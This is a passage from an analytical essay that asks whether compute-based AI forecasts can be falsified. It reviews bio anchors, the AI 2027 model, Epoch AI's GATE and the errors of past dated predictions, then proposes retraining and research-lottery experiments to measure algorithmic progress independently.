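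On LessWrong, nostalgebraist offers another reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The thread points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up may just reflect its later adoption of large-scale reasoning training. On this account, a forecaster could have predicted the second speed-up from the first, but only by knowing about the training recipe, and neither could have been predicted from growth in compute.

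### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's earlier GPT releases each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the reason with rough costs. A developer might spend $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it would get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI didn't have time for the extra testing and specialized data needed to apply those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

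The scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can be used to reconstruct each kind of forecast. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 on this scale, and GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Before April 2024, the best models were gaining 0.352 a year. The table starts from GPT-4 and assumes that GPT-5 used as much compute as GPT-4.5, so the true predictions for GPT-5 in the first two rows would be somewhat lower.

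| Forecast based on | GPT-4.5 (scored 2.09) | GPT-5 (scored 2.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Effective compute, with A growing 3× a year | 2.35 | 2.44 |
| The date | 2.29 | 2.45 |

Training compute alone gave the closest prediction for GPT-4.5. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* similarly found GPT-4.5 on or slightly above the trend extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. For GPT-5, the prediction from training compute alone was off by 0.66, nearly a year's progress even at the faster pace that followed April 2024.

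Effective compute and the date gave nearly the same predictions, which were too high for GPT-4.5 and too low for GPT-5. A faster rate for A doesn't fix the forecast, because 10× a year would have given about 2.75 and 2.93, too high for both models. The date row is a slightly unfair test of the time trend, because the trend describes the best models available and GPT-4.5 was not the best when it came out.

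These misses disappear when A is set after the scores are known. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by 0.56, which implies a multiplier of about 27 if both models used the same compute, or about 55 if GPT-5 used half as much. If GPT-5 had scored only 2.30, the multiplier at equal compute would have been 3.5, and the equation C = F(A × T) would have held just as exactly. The estimate of 27 is also uncertain, because the slopes of the separate Llama generations give values from 16 to more than 100.

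Effective compute could have been put to better use. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures that Anthropic published, shows that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had almost the same pretraining loss. Most of the difference between them therefore came from reasoning training and the longer answers that go with it. That difference was 0.51 on the Rosetta Stone scale, and both models were public by December 2024. Adding 0.51 to GPT-4.5's score gives a prediction of 2.60 for GPT-5, which actually scored 2.65.

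Here A comes from one pair of models and is used to predict another, so the reasoning isn't circular. But the prediction was reconstructed after the fact, using scores from a single statistical fit that included GPT-5. If GPT-5 used a third of GPT-4.5's compute, the prediction falls to about 2.41. Starting from GPT-4 instead, and adding the same 0.51 to the 2.44 in the table, gives 2.95. The good result depends on starting from GPT-4.5, which had itself fallen short of the effective compute forecast.

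Tests like these also need values of training compute, T, that weren't inferred from capability. Epoch AI lists 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it inferred that figure from the model's benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

### Models since GPT-5

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon dominate the budget. The company's own figures suggest a slower return at Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as stating that its leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, often considerably less, and reports a clarification that this includes post-training. That is at most about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, a model more than three years older. Vladimir Nesov replies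 that the statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Capability growth did not slow to match. The ECI is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150, and by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models, so a forecast based on the date alone would again have been too low.

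Effective compute gives a range wide enough to include the result. This forecast starts from August 2025 and uses Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute. If T grows 4× a year, the best model 15 months later scores about 170 if A grows 3× a year, and 180 if A grows 10×. If T does not grow, the same two rates for A give 159 and 169, both too low. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the forecast succeeded, because Fable 5.2's training compute is not public.

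Pretraining loss has also started to fall faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated the later decline.

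A change this abrupt can help distinguish the three forecasts, but a test also needs each model's training compute, and METR plotted loss against release date. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break occurred because OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, and could then use two years of research and a backlog of unused compute at once. If so, part of the jump is T and part is A, and a forecaster with OpenAI's records might have predicted it from compute.

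Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much of a model's capability unexplained. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), according to oaoage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The GPT-4 report's success at predicting loss therefore doesn't carry over to today's models, which get much of their ability from later training.

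Two predictions are still open. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods from 2026 multiply effective compute by about 3, so that a developer using them could match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP. A training run could contradict this, although both numbers are guesses from outside the company. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 has already produced groundbreaking mathematics, and at the 2026 pace, reaching 0.70 would take about five months. Pachocki's forecast doesn't mention compute, and "transformative" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether the forecast has come true.

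## Are compute-based forecasts unfalsifiable?

Compute-based forecasts can turn out wrong, and some already have. The definition of effective compute can't be false, but forecasters combine it with growth rates, a compute threshold for the predicted AI and a date, all of which can be wrong. The threshold is the hardest to check, because nobody can test it until that AI arrives or clearly fails to. Until then, a forecaster who gets something wrong can choose which assumption to revise.

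### Refutation and its loopholes

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted how much starlight would bend near the sun, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that the prediction was wrong. Adler explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. On his theory, a man who tries to drown a child needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies saving one needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper could think of no behavior that would count against Adler's theory. Similarly, no score can count against a multiplier that a researcher calculates from that score.

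Even a theory that makes definite predictions can be kept when one of them fails. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment tests a group of assumptions at once, including ones about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. W. V. Quine went further in 1951, writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs.

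Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet, and calculated where a new one should be. Johann Galle looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

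In a 1970 essay on research programmes, Imre Lakatos used cases like these to distinguish good revisions from bad ones. A revision is progressive if it predicts something new and some of the new predictions come true, and degenerating if it only accounts for the failure. Lakatos set no limit on how long a theory may degenerate, so its defenders can always ask for more time.

### What could count against each part

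The parts of a compute-based forecast differ in how easily evidence could refute them. The table uses Cotra's 2020 forecast as an example. That forecast estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from biological anchors, which are comparisons with the human brain and with evolution.

| Part of the forecast | Cotra's version | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of E | Training compute multiplied by the saving from better algorithms | Nothing |
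| One number is enough | Enough effective compute produces transformative AI, whether it comes from chips or algorithms | Two recipes with equal E and very different abilities |
| Growth rates | Algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year | Measurements over the next few years |
| Threshold | The compute needed with 2020 algorithms | Transformative AI arriving far below it, or not arriving far above it |
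| Dated probability | A 50% chance by about 2050 | A poor score once the date has passed |

The loophole that Duhem described is largest for the threshold. Suppose a forecaster sets it at 10^35 FLOP of effective compute. Years later, the largest training run uses 10^29 FLOP, and published growth rates imply that A has reached 10^6, so E is at the threshold. No transformative AI appears. The forecaster may have set the threshold too low, overestimated A, or been wrong that one number is enough to predict transformative AI. Nobody could directly tell the first two errors apart, because that would require training a 2020 recipe with 10^35 FLOP.

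Probabilistic forecasts are hard to refute for another reason. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast isn't strictly refuted, because 10% events happen one time in ten. Popper acknowledged this problem and suggested that scientists agree to treat very improbable results as refutations. Forecasters usually score their predictions instead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. One bad score may be bad luck, but a long run of them is evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

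### What went wrong with biological anchors

By 2026, most forecasters thought Cotra's median of about 2050 was far too late. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten traced the error to the forecast's inputs, using a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast chips would get cheaper. They made a small error by ignoring the growing length of training runs, and a larger one by expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×.

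A simplified calculation shows how much this input matters. Alexander describes the gap between 2020's models and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If algorithms account for 1.3× of the expected 3.6×, physical compute accounts for the other 2.8×. The table keeps every growth rate constant, so its dates are earlier than those of Cotra, who expected spending growth to slow.

| Source of the rate for algorithms | Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of E | Years to gain a factor of 10^12 |
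|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 assumption | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown's measurement, unadjusted | 1.7× | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Epoch AI | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI, with its figure for physical compute as well | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting the rate for algorithms removes more than eight years, and correcting physical compute removes another year and a half. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the result was AGI in 2030.

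Alexander concludes that the corrected forecast would have seemed prescient six years later, because it matches what forecasters expect now. This support is limited because AGI hasn't arrived, and many of those forecasters extrapolate effective compute themselves, so their agreement isn't an independent check. The data contradicted a growth rate but haven't tested the anchors, which set the threshold. Alexander says the anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, but allows that this may be luck.

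### Correction or rescue?

The best evidence that this was an honest correction is that people had identified the faulty input before it failed. Cotra wrote in 2020, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and said that this part of the model had received the least time. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing, also mentioned that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. About two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it used a single rate instead of a range.

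The input was also easy to adjust. Cotra began with Hernandez and Brown's result that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Alexander explains the actual speed with the opposite argument, that AlexNet's score was an easy target with little room left for improvement, while harder tasks left more. Both arguments are reasonable, and a forecaster could have used either one to justify a very different date.

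This is why a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely settled the conclusion in advance. The reader thought that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. The reader was alleging ordinary motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception. The reply was that a closer look had made this less likely, because Cotra had used the only study available and had little room to choose another number. According to the reply, even rounding that study's result up instead of down would have given a date much too late.

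The reply overstates its case. Cotra's report also cited Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in six fields, although that study suggested slightly slower progress and so wouldn't have helped. The claim about rounding up depends on how far one rounds. At an improvement of 30% a year, the compute needed halves about every 32 months, twice as long as Hernandez and Brown's 16. Halving their figure instead of doubling it gives 8 months, or 2.8× a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. At that rate, the wait in the simplified calculation would have been 13.5 years instead of 21.6.

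So Cotra had room to reach a much earlier date, although that doesn't show that anyone used the room to reach a preferred one. The reader replied that Cotra had moved the median to about 2040 in 2022 by making about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra attributed most of them to further thought and conversation, not to events in the world. This shows that other inputs could move. But the 2022 update came before ChatGPT, which was the big shift in public opinion according to the same discussion, so Cotra was not simply following public opinion. The reader conceded that the social-pressure hypothesis is itself "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

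The revision isn't yet "progressive" by Lakatos's standard, because Crox used data from 2020 to 2025 to explain an error about the same years, and the new prediction, AGI around 2030, is still untested. The new rate is also uncertain, since published estimates of A's growth range from about 3× to 60× a year and Whitfill's criticism would put it much lower. But the revised forecast is riskier than the original, because a prediction of 2030 can be proven wrong twenty years sooner than a prediction of 2050.

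### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a paradigm change that wouldn't count as algorithmic progress. Nobody in 1900, for example, could have built an airplane by spending more on existing methods. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

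Alexander replies that no such change has occurred, that scaling laws have mostly held, and that progress has been measurable in effective compute all along. The last point gives him less support than it seems to, because any improvement that the old recipe could match with enough compute has a multiplier by definition. Converting an improvement into effective compute therefore can't show that the paradigm stayed the same. Only an improvement that no amount of compute could match would have no multiplier, and nobody can afford the training runs needed to identify one.

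The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky was right anyway. It identifies the change as test-time compute, the computation a reasoning model uses to produce its answers, which sped up progress even though GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute. This doesn't feel like as large a shift as transformers, though, the post says. A commenter replies that longer thinking gave the field about two years of progress almost for free, but can't replace larger training runs for long because it soon costs more than hiring people. On that view, Cotra got the date wrong but her method is still sound.

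The post also objects to averaging estimates that nobody understands. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by only about 4.6×, so rough estimates can work surprisingly well. The arithmetic fails if one guess is meaningless. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, more than 90% of which came from nematode worms. Alexander points out that the extreme anchors cancel, and that the model gives nearly the same dates with only its middle anchor. The post replies that one absurd estimate is reason to doubt the others produced by the same method.

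Yudkowsky's position is in some respects as hard to refute as Cotra's. AGI before 2050 would support his position whether it came from scaling or a new idea, and his critics can count almost any new technique as algorithmic progress. Neither side has specified how a paradigm change would appear in the data.

### The dispute under *AI 2027*

A critic of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* looked for an assumption that could soon be proved wrong. The critic read the model as requiring the compute for a given level of performance to fall by about 4.6× a year, argued that no such rate had ever lasted much beyond a year and a half, and offered to bet against even 3.5× a year.

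Another commenter proposed DeepSeek-V3 as a counterexample because it was clearly better than GPT-4 but took less compute. Epoch AI estimates about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The critic replied that this was less than a 6-fold difference, whereas a rate of 3.5× a year would give about 9× over the 1.75 years between the two models. (At 4.6× a year it would be about 14×.) The critic also suspected that GPT-4 had used more compute than it needed, and that DeepSeek had trained partly on another model's outputs.

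This check compares only one pair of models, so it can rule out very slow or very fast progress but can't distinguish 2× a year from 4×. A ratio of 5.9 over 1.75 years is about 2.8× a year. That is a minimum if DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, but if the critic's suspicions are right, it overstates the improvement in training methods. The compute figures are also estimates. If the true ratio were twice as large, the rate would be about 4.1× a year, and if it were half as large, about 1.9×.

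The defender then pointed out that a key feature of the forecast didn't rest on compute efficiency. The model allowed the time horizon to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. That choice came from a view about how effective compute translates into longer tasks. The critic answered that if efficiency wasn't central, it was hard to see how the forecast differed from simply asserting an early date.

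The assumption about the curve's shape had the largest effect on the forecast date. It can be tested, but more slowly than most of the other assumptions. Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. Ten doublings then take about 29 months, compared with 45 at a constant pace, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. But the first three doublings take 12.2 months instead of 13.5, so after a year the two curves differ by only about a month of progress. That is far too little to detect when the uncertainty about one model's horizon, such as the 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, spans more than three doublings.

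The discussion also covered how much the forecast depended on AI speeding up its own development. One commenter guessed that removing this effect would move one median date from about 2029 to 2031, then ran the code and got March 2031. This tested the commenter's understanding of the model rather than the model's accuracy, but it showed readers how much the forecast depended on one disputed input.

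The AI 2027 scenario contained checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario, where 1× is exactly on pace. It reports an overall pace of about 65%, which a preliminary update in July raised to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse indicator and kept the lower figure. At 65%, the scenario's explosive phase of AI research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

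In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues stopped relying on the time horizon alone to set the threshold, explaining that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their dates moved only slightly, which a critic could see as finding a new way to reach the same conclusion, though the group could see it as agreement between two methods. But the change exposed the forecast to a new kind of evidence, as Lakatos thought a revision should.

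That evidence arrived in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues called AI's contribution very unexpected and calculated that it was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human research teams before 2029, and all of them now expect it in 2027. Their earlier forecast proved too slow, and they publicly revised it within days.

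They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. The model treats the remaining step as one more research milestone, but progress in other fields might have to wait for data from outside AI. METR's report didn't test the model's assumption, so it couldn't confirm it.

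### Dated forecasts that failed

Predictions about AI that name a date are often wrong, and lately they have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records on geopolitical questions). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

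| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
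| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| When AI solves a problem like the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of a 2024 survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. One such miss could be bad luck, but the misses in the table are all in the same direction, which suggests a shared mistake. They also aren't five independent tests, because if AI as a whole moves faster than expected, all of these questions resolve early.

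Little of this record concerns compute. Todd blames the errors in the early forecasts on a choice between two trends over time. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and Todd often predicted something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve, treating a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent rise on a logarithmic scale is from 10% to 20%. The survey collected researchers' opinions, and Todd doesn't report what the panel's other forecasters relied on.

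*AI 2027* is the only entry whose model explicitly used compute, and a revenue prediction doesn't test that part of the model. Todd estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace the scenario predicted, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Todd's March 2025 article is a partial exception among the rest, since it argued that four drivers, including larger training runs and longer thinking, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but Todd mostly underestimated the capabilities they would produce by the end of 2026. Cotra's forecast similarly got the growth of physical inputs roughly right but the results of that growth wrong.

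Forecasts of T alone have a better record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) credits Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* with predicting that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone could check that prediction without judging how capable the resulting model was.

### The defense in *GATE*

*GATE*, which presents Epoch AI's economic model, gives the fullest defense of effective compute and concedes much of the criticism. It argues that scaling laws predict performance from compute remarkably well, that better algorithms measurably reduce the compute needed, and that few other quantities predict progress as well as the two combined. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it concerns training compute under a fixed recipe. The evidence that effective compute predicts progress is much weaker, because researchers usually measure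 the compute saved by better algorithms from the same kind of performance they want to predict.

The paper then lists factors that a single number leaves out. Some advances only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while others open up new abilities and save little compute on the old ones. Some training steps must happen in sequence, so adding chips eventually stops helping. The paper cites work on how fast data can move between chips and says that this could severely limit training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The number also omits the supply of training data. The paper acknowledges that AI could therefore reach key thresholds earlier or later than the model suggests, and says that researchers understand the difference between the two kinds of advance too poorly to model them separately.

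That is a reasonable defense of a simplification, but not of a precise date, since nobody knows even the direction of the error. *GATE* is also a tool for exploring scenarios. Users can set the compute needed for full automation and how gradually automation approaches it, so the model makes no prediction until someone chooses those settings. The paper notes that the model has no market prices or wages, which would have helped outsiders check it.

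*GATE* does make a somewhat more falsifiable claim about test-time compute. It multiplies effective training compute by I^(1/m), where I is the extra computation used for answering and m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, using 100 times as much computation for answers is equivalent to having ten times the training compute. Yudkowsky's supporters could call this a patch for a change that the older forecasts missed, but the paper also limits how far one kind of compute can replace the other. Most techniques for trading between them stop working after a factor of 10 to 100, and combinations of techniques rarely get beyond a few factors of ten. A small model that matched a vastly larger one just by thinking longer would contradict this.

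In the model's optional treatment of uncertainty, an imaginary planner starts with many possible curves relating training compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and assigns each a probability. As the economy develops, the planner discards every curve that doesn't match the automation seen so far and raises the probabilities of the rest. This is a small-scale version of Popper's method, but every curve takes effective compute as its input. The planner can therefore learn that a threshold was wrong, but not that effective compute was the wrong thing to measure. Learning that would require two systems with the same effective compute but different abilities, and the simulation contains only one system at a time.

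## What tests could break the circle?

To break the circle, researchers have to measure the efficiency multiplier A without using the scores they want it to explain, then use it to predict a result that nobody has seen. This would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at small scale. At the size of today's largest models, it would cost well over $100 million or require access to records that only AI companies hold.

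### Retraining an old recipe

The most direct test is to train models of several sizes with both an old and a new recipe. This checks the assumptions that the compute saving is the same at every scale and on every task.

For the older recipe X and the newer recipe Y from the earlier example, the price of computing can come from nanochat, the small modern model that matches GPT-2. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training it took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 low-precision training operations per second. If a run achieves 40% of that, a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

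| Runs | Training compute | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at three sizes | 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP | Draw X's curve of loss against compute | $2,300 |
| Y, small | 10^20 FLOP | Find A | $200 |
| Y, large | 10^22 FLOP | Set the scores that X should reach | $21,000 |
| X, large | A × 10^22 FLOP | Check the prediction | $104,000 if A is 5 |

To find A, the researchers look up how much compute X needs to reach the small Y model's loss. Suppose it is 5 × 10^20 FLOP, so A is 5. They then train the large Y model, test it on ten kinds of task that were not used to measure A, such as translation and programming, and publish the scores. If one multiplier is enough, X trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP will get the same ten scores.

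It won't match them exactly, because two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, and the researchers train each model three times, which raises the total cost from $128,000 to about $380,000. A gap of more than about 2.5 points on any task would then be very unlikely to be luck. If X gains ten points from ten times the compute, a gap that size means the multiplier has risen from 5 to about 9, so the test would miss smaller changes. It would easily detect a change as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. On their fitted curves, the compute saved by that switch grows about sixfold between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, which would leave X almost eight points short.

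The pattern of misses also matters. If X falls short by a similar amount of compute on all ten tasks, the saving grew with scale, and forecasters could fix the model by using a multiplier that rises with scale. If X matches Y on seven tasks and falls far short on three, no single value of A describes the pair at any scale, which is a more serious problem for effective compute.

Researchers have to decide what counts as the old recipe. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because turning it off clearly improved the loss. They also used one layer, which beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. A less carefully built LSTM would have done worse, which would have raised the transformer's multiplier. Forecasters want to know what the old design could have achieved with more compute,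 so they need the best version of it, with as much tuning as the new one gets. Tuning every large run would take a lot of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues found good learning rates for a range of sizes and fitted a smooth curve through them.

Another problem is that recently collected training text may contain answers to published tests and passages written by newer models. Y would then score higher for reasons that extra compute could not reproduce in X. Writing new test questions after collecting the text prevents leaked answers from raising Y's score, but Y could still benefit from the passages written by newer models.

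Even the large runs in this design use about a ten-thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs. A final pair at 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $125 million, and five-sixths of that would pay for the larger run, which would produce a model that nobody wants.

### Forecasting A from research effort

If A measures something real about algorithms, it should rise faster when companies put more effort into research. A forecaster could therefore predict A from the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute, without looking at any model's capability, and compare the prediction with a later retraining result.

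This needs a formula that relates research effort to new ideas, which economists call an ideas production function. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast used the standard form, from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, in which A's growth is proportional to R^λ / A^β. (λ is the return to extra effort, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find.) There R stood for experimental compute alone. Ho and Whitfill, in their 2025 article, combine the number of researchers, H, with experimental compute, K:

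R = H^0.33 × K^0.67

The exponents come from spending. If a company buys the mix of people and chips that gives it the most research per dollar, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute's share was between 59% and 75%.

Estimates from OpenAI's records since late 2022 put growth at about 3.7× a year for compute, 2.3× for staff and 3× for A. On these estimates, research effort grew 3.2× a year. On a logarithmic scale, A grew about 0.95 times as fast as effort, and this ratio equals λ/β when growth is steady.

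So far this is still circular, because the 0.95 comes from A's past growth. It becomes a test when a forecaster applies the formula to a period when compute and staff grow at different rates than before. Suppose growth in compute falls to 2× a year and growth in staff to 1.5×. Under the formula, A's growth will eventually fall from 3× a year to about 1.8×. How soon depends on β, which can't be estimated from steady growth. After one year, A would be growing about 2.2× a year if β is 1 and 2.7× if β is 0.25. A forecaster who hasn't chosen β in advance could explain away almost any result in the first year or two.

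If the inputs slowed and retraining still showed A growing 3× a year several years later, the formula would be wrong, and forecasters would have no reason to tie A's future to research budgets. Effective compute could still describe models, but the growth of A, one of its two factors, would be unexplained.

The inputs are easy to record but hard to define. Ho and Whitfill point out that ideas spill over between fields and organizations. For example, the residual connections in transformers, which let information skip layers, came from image recognition. A count of one company's staff misses such contributions.

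AI now does some of the research, which could bring capability back into the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding the compute that companies use to run AI researchers as a third input, weighted by its share of the budget. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But a better model does better work with the same hour of computing, and adjusting for that requires a measure of how good the model is. The cleanest version of the test would cover the years before 2025, when coding agents contributed little.

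### Changing compute on purpose

Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute. One would swap old and new training data while keeping everything else the same, to measure how much of the growth in A comes from data. Another would randomly give some researchers more compute and compare the improvements each group finds.

Suppose 40 researchers each spend three months trying to reduce the compute that a small model needs, and a lottery gives half of them four times the usual budget for experiments. The others achieve an average saving of 1.10×. What the lucky half should achieve depends on the exponent on K, if λ is 1:

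| Exponent on experimental compute | Meaning | Predicted saving with four times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compute doesn't limit research | 1.10× |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's estimate | 1.27× |
| 1 | Research is proportional to compute | 1.46× |

A result near the top row would count against forecasts in which a slowdown in compute also slows algorithms. A result near the bottom row would count against forecasts in which AI researchers keep improving A with a fixed stock of chips. At $25,000 a month each, the researchers alone would cost $3 million. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. However, the factors that limit agents may differ from those that limit people.

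Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a sound experiment can still rest on a wrong model. They also acknowledge that only organizations that can afford a frontier training run can test whether a saving holds at frontier scale. One reader of the article doubted that academic experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and thought it would be better to study which research tasks AI can't yet do.

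A lottery could also assign training compute. If a dozen teams developed recipes independently and then drew lots for their training compute, the best teams would be no more likely than the others to get the largest runs. This would remove the selection bias that Whitfill identified in published estimates.

Events outside a company's control sometimes determine how much compute it gets. American export controls, for example, limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Suppose they slowed the growth of a company's training compute from 4× a year to 2×, while A kept growing 3×. Its effective compute would grow 6× a year instead of 12×. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, it would gain about 12 points a year instead of 16. If it still gained 16, that would count against effective compute, provided that the company really had less compute.

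That condition is hard to check, since companies can stockpile chips, rent them abroad or buy them illegally. The controls also reduce the compute available for experiments, so growth in A should slow as well. Scarcity may also change which algorithms people look for, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, which would push A in the opposite direction.

Local opposition to data centers is a smaller accident of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026 after residents opposed them. Residents don't choose which projects to oppose based on the quality of a company's algorithms, so a canceled site is close to a random cut in compute. The effect may be too small to detect if the company can build elsewhere.

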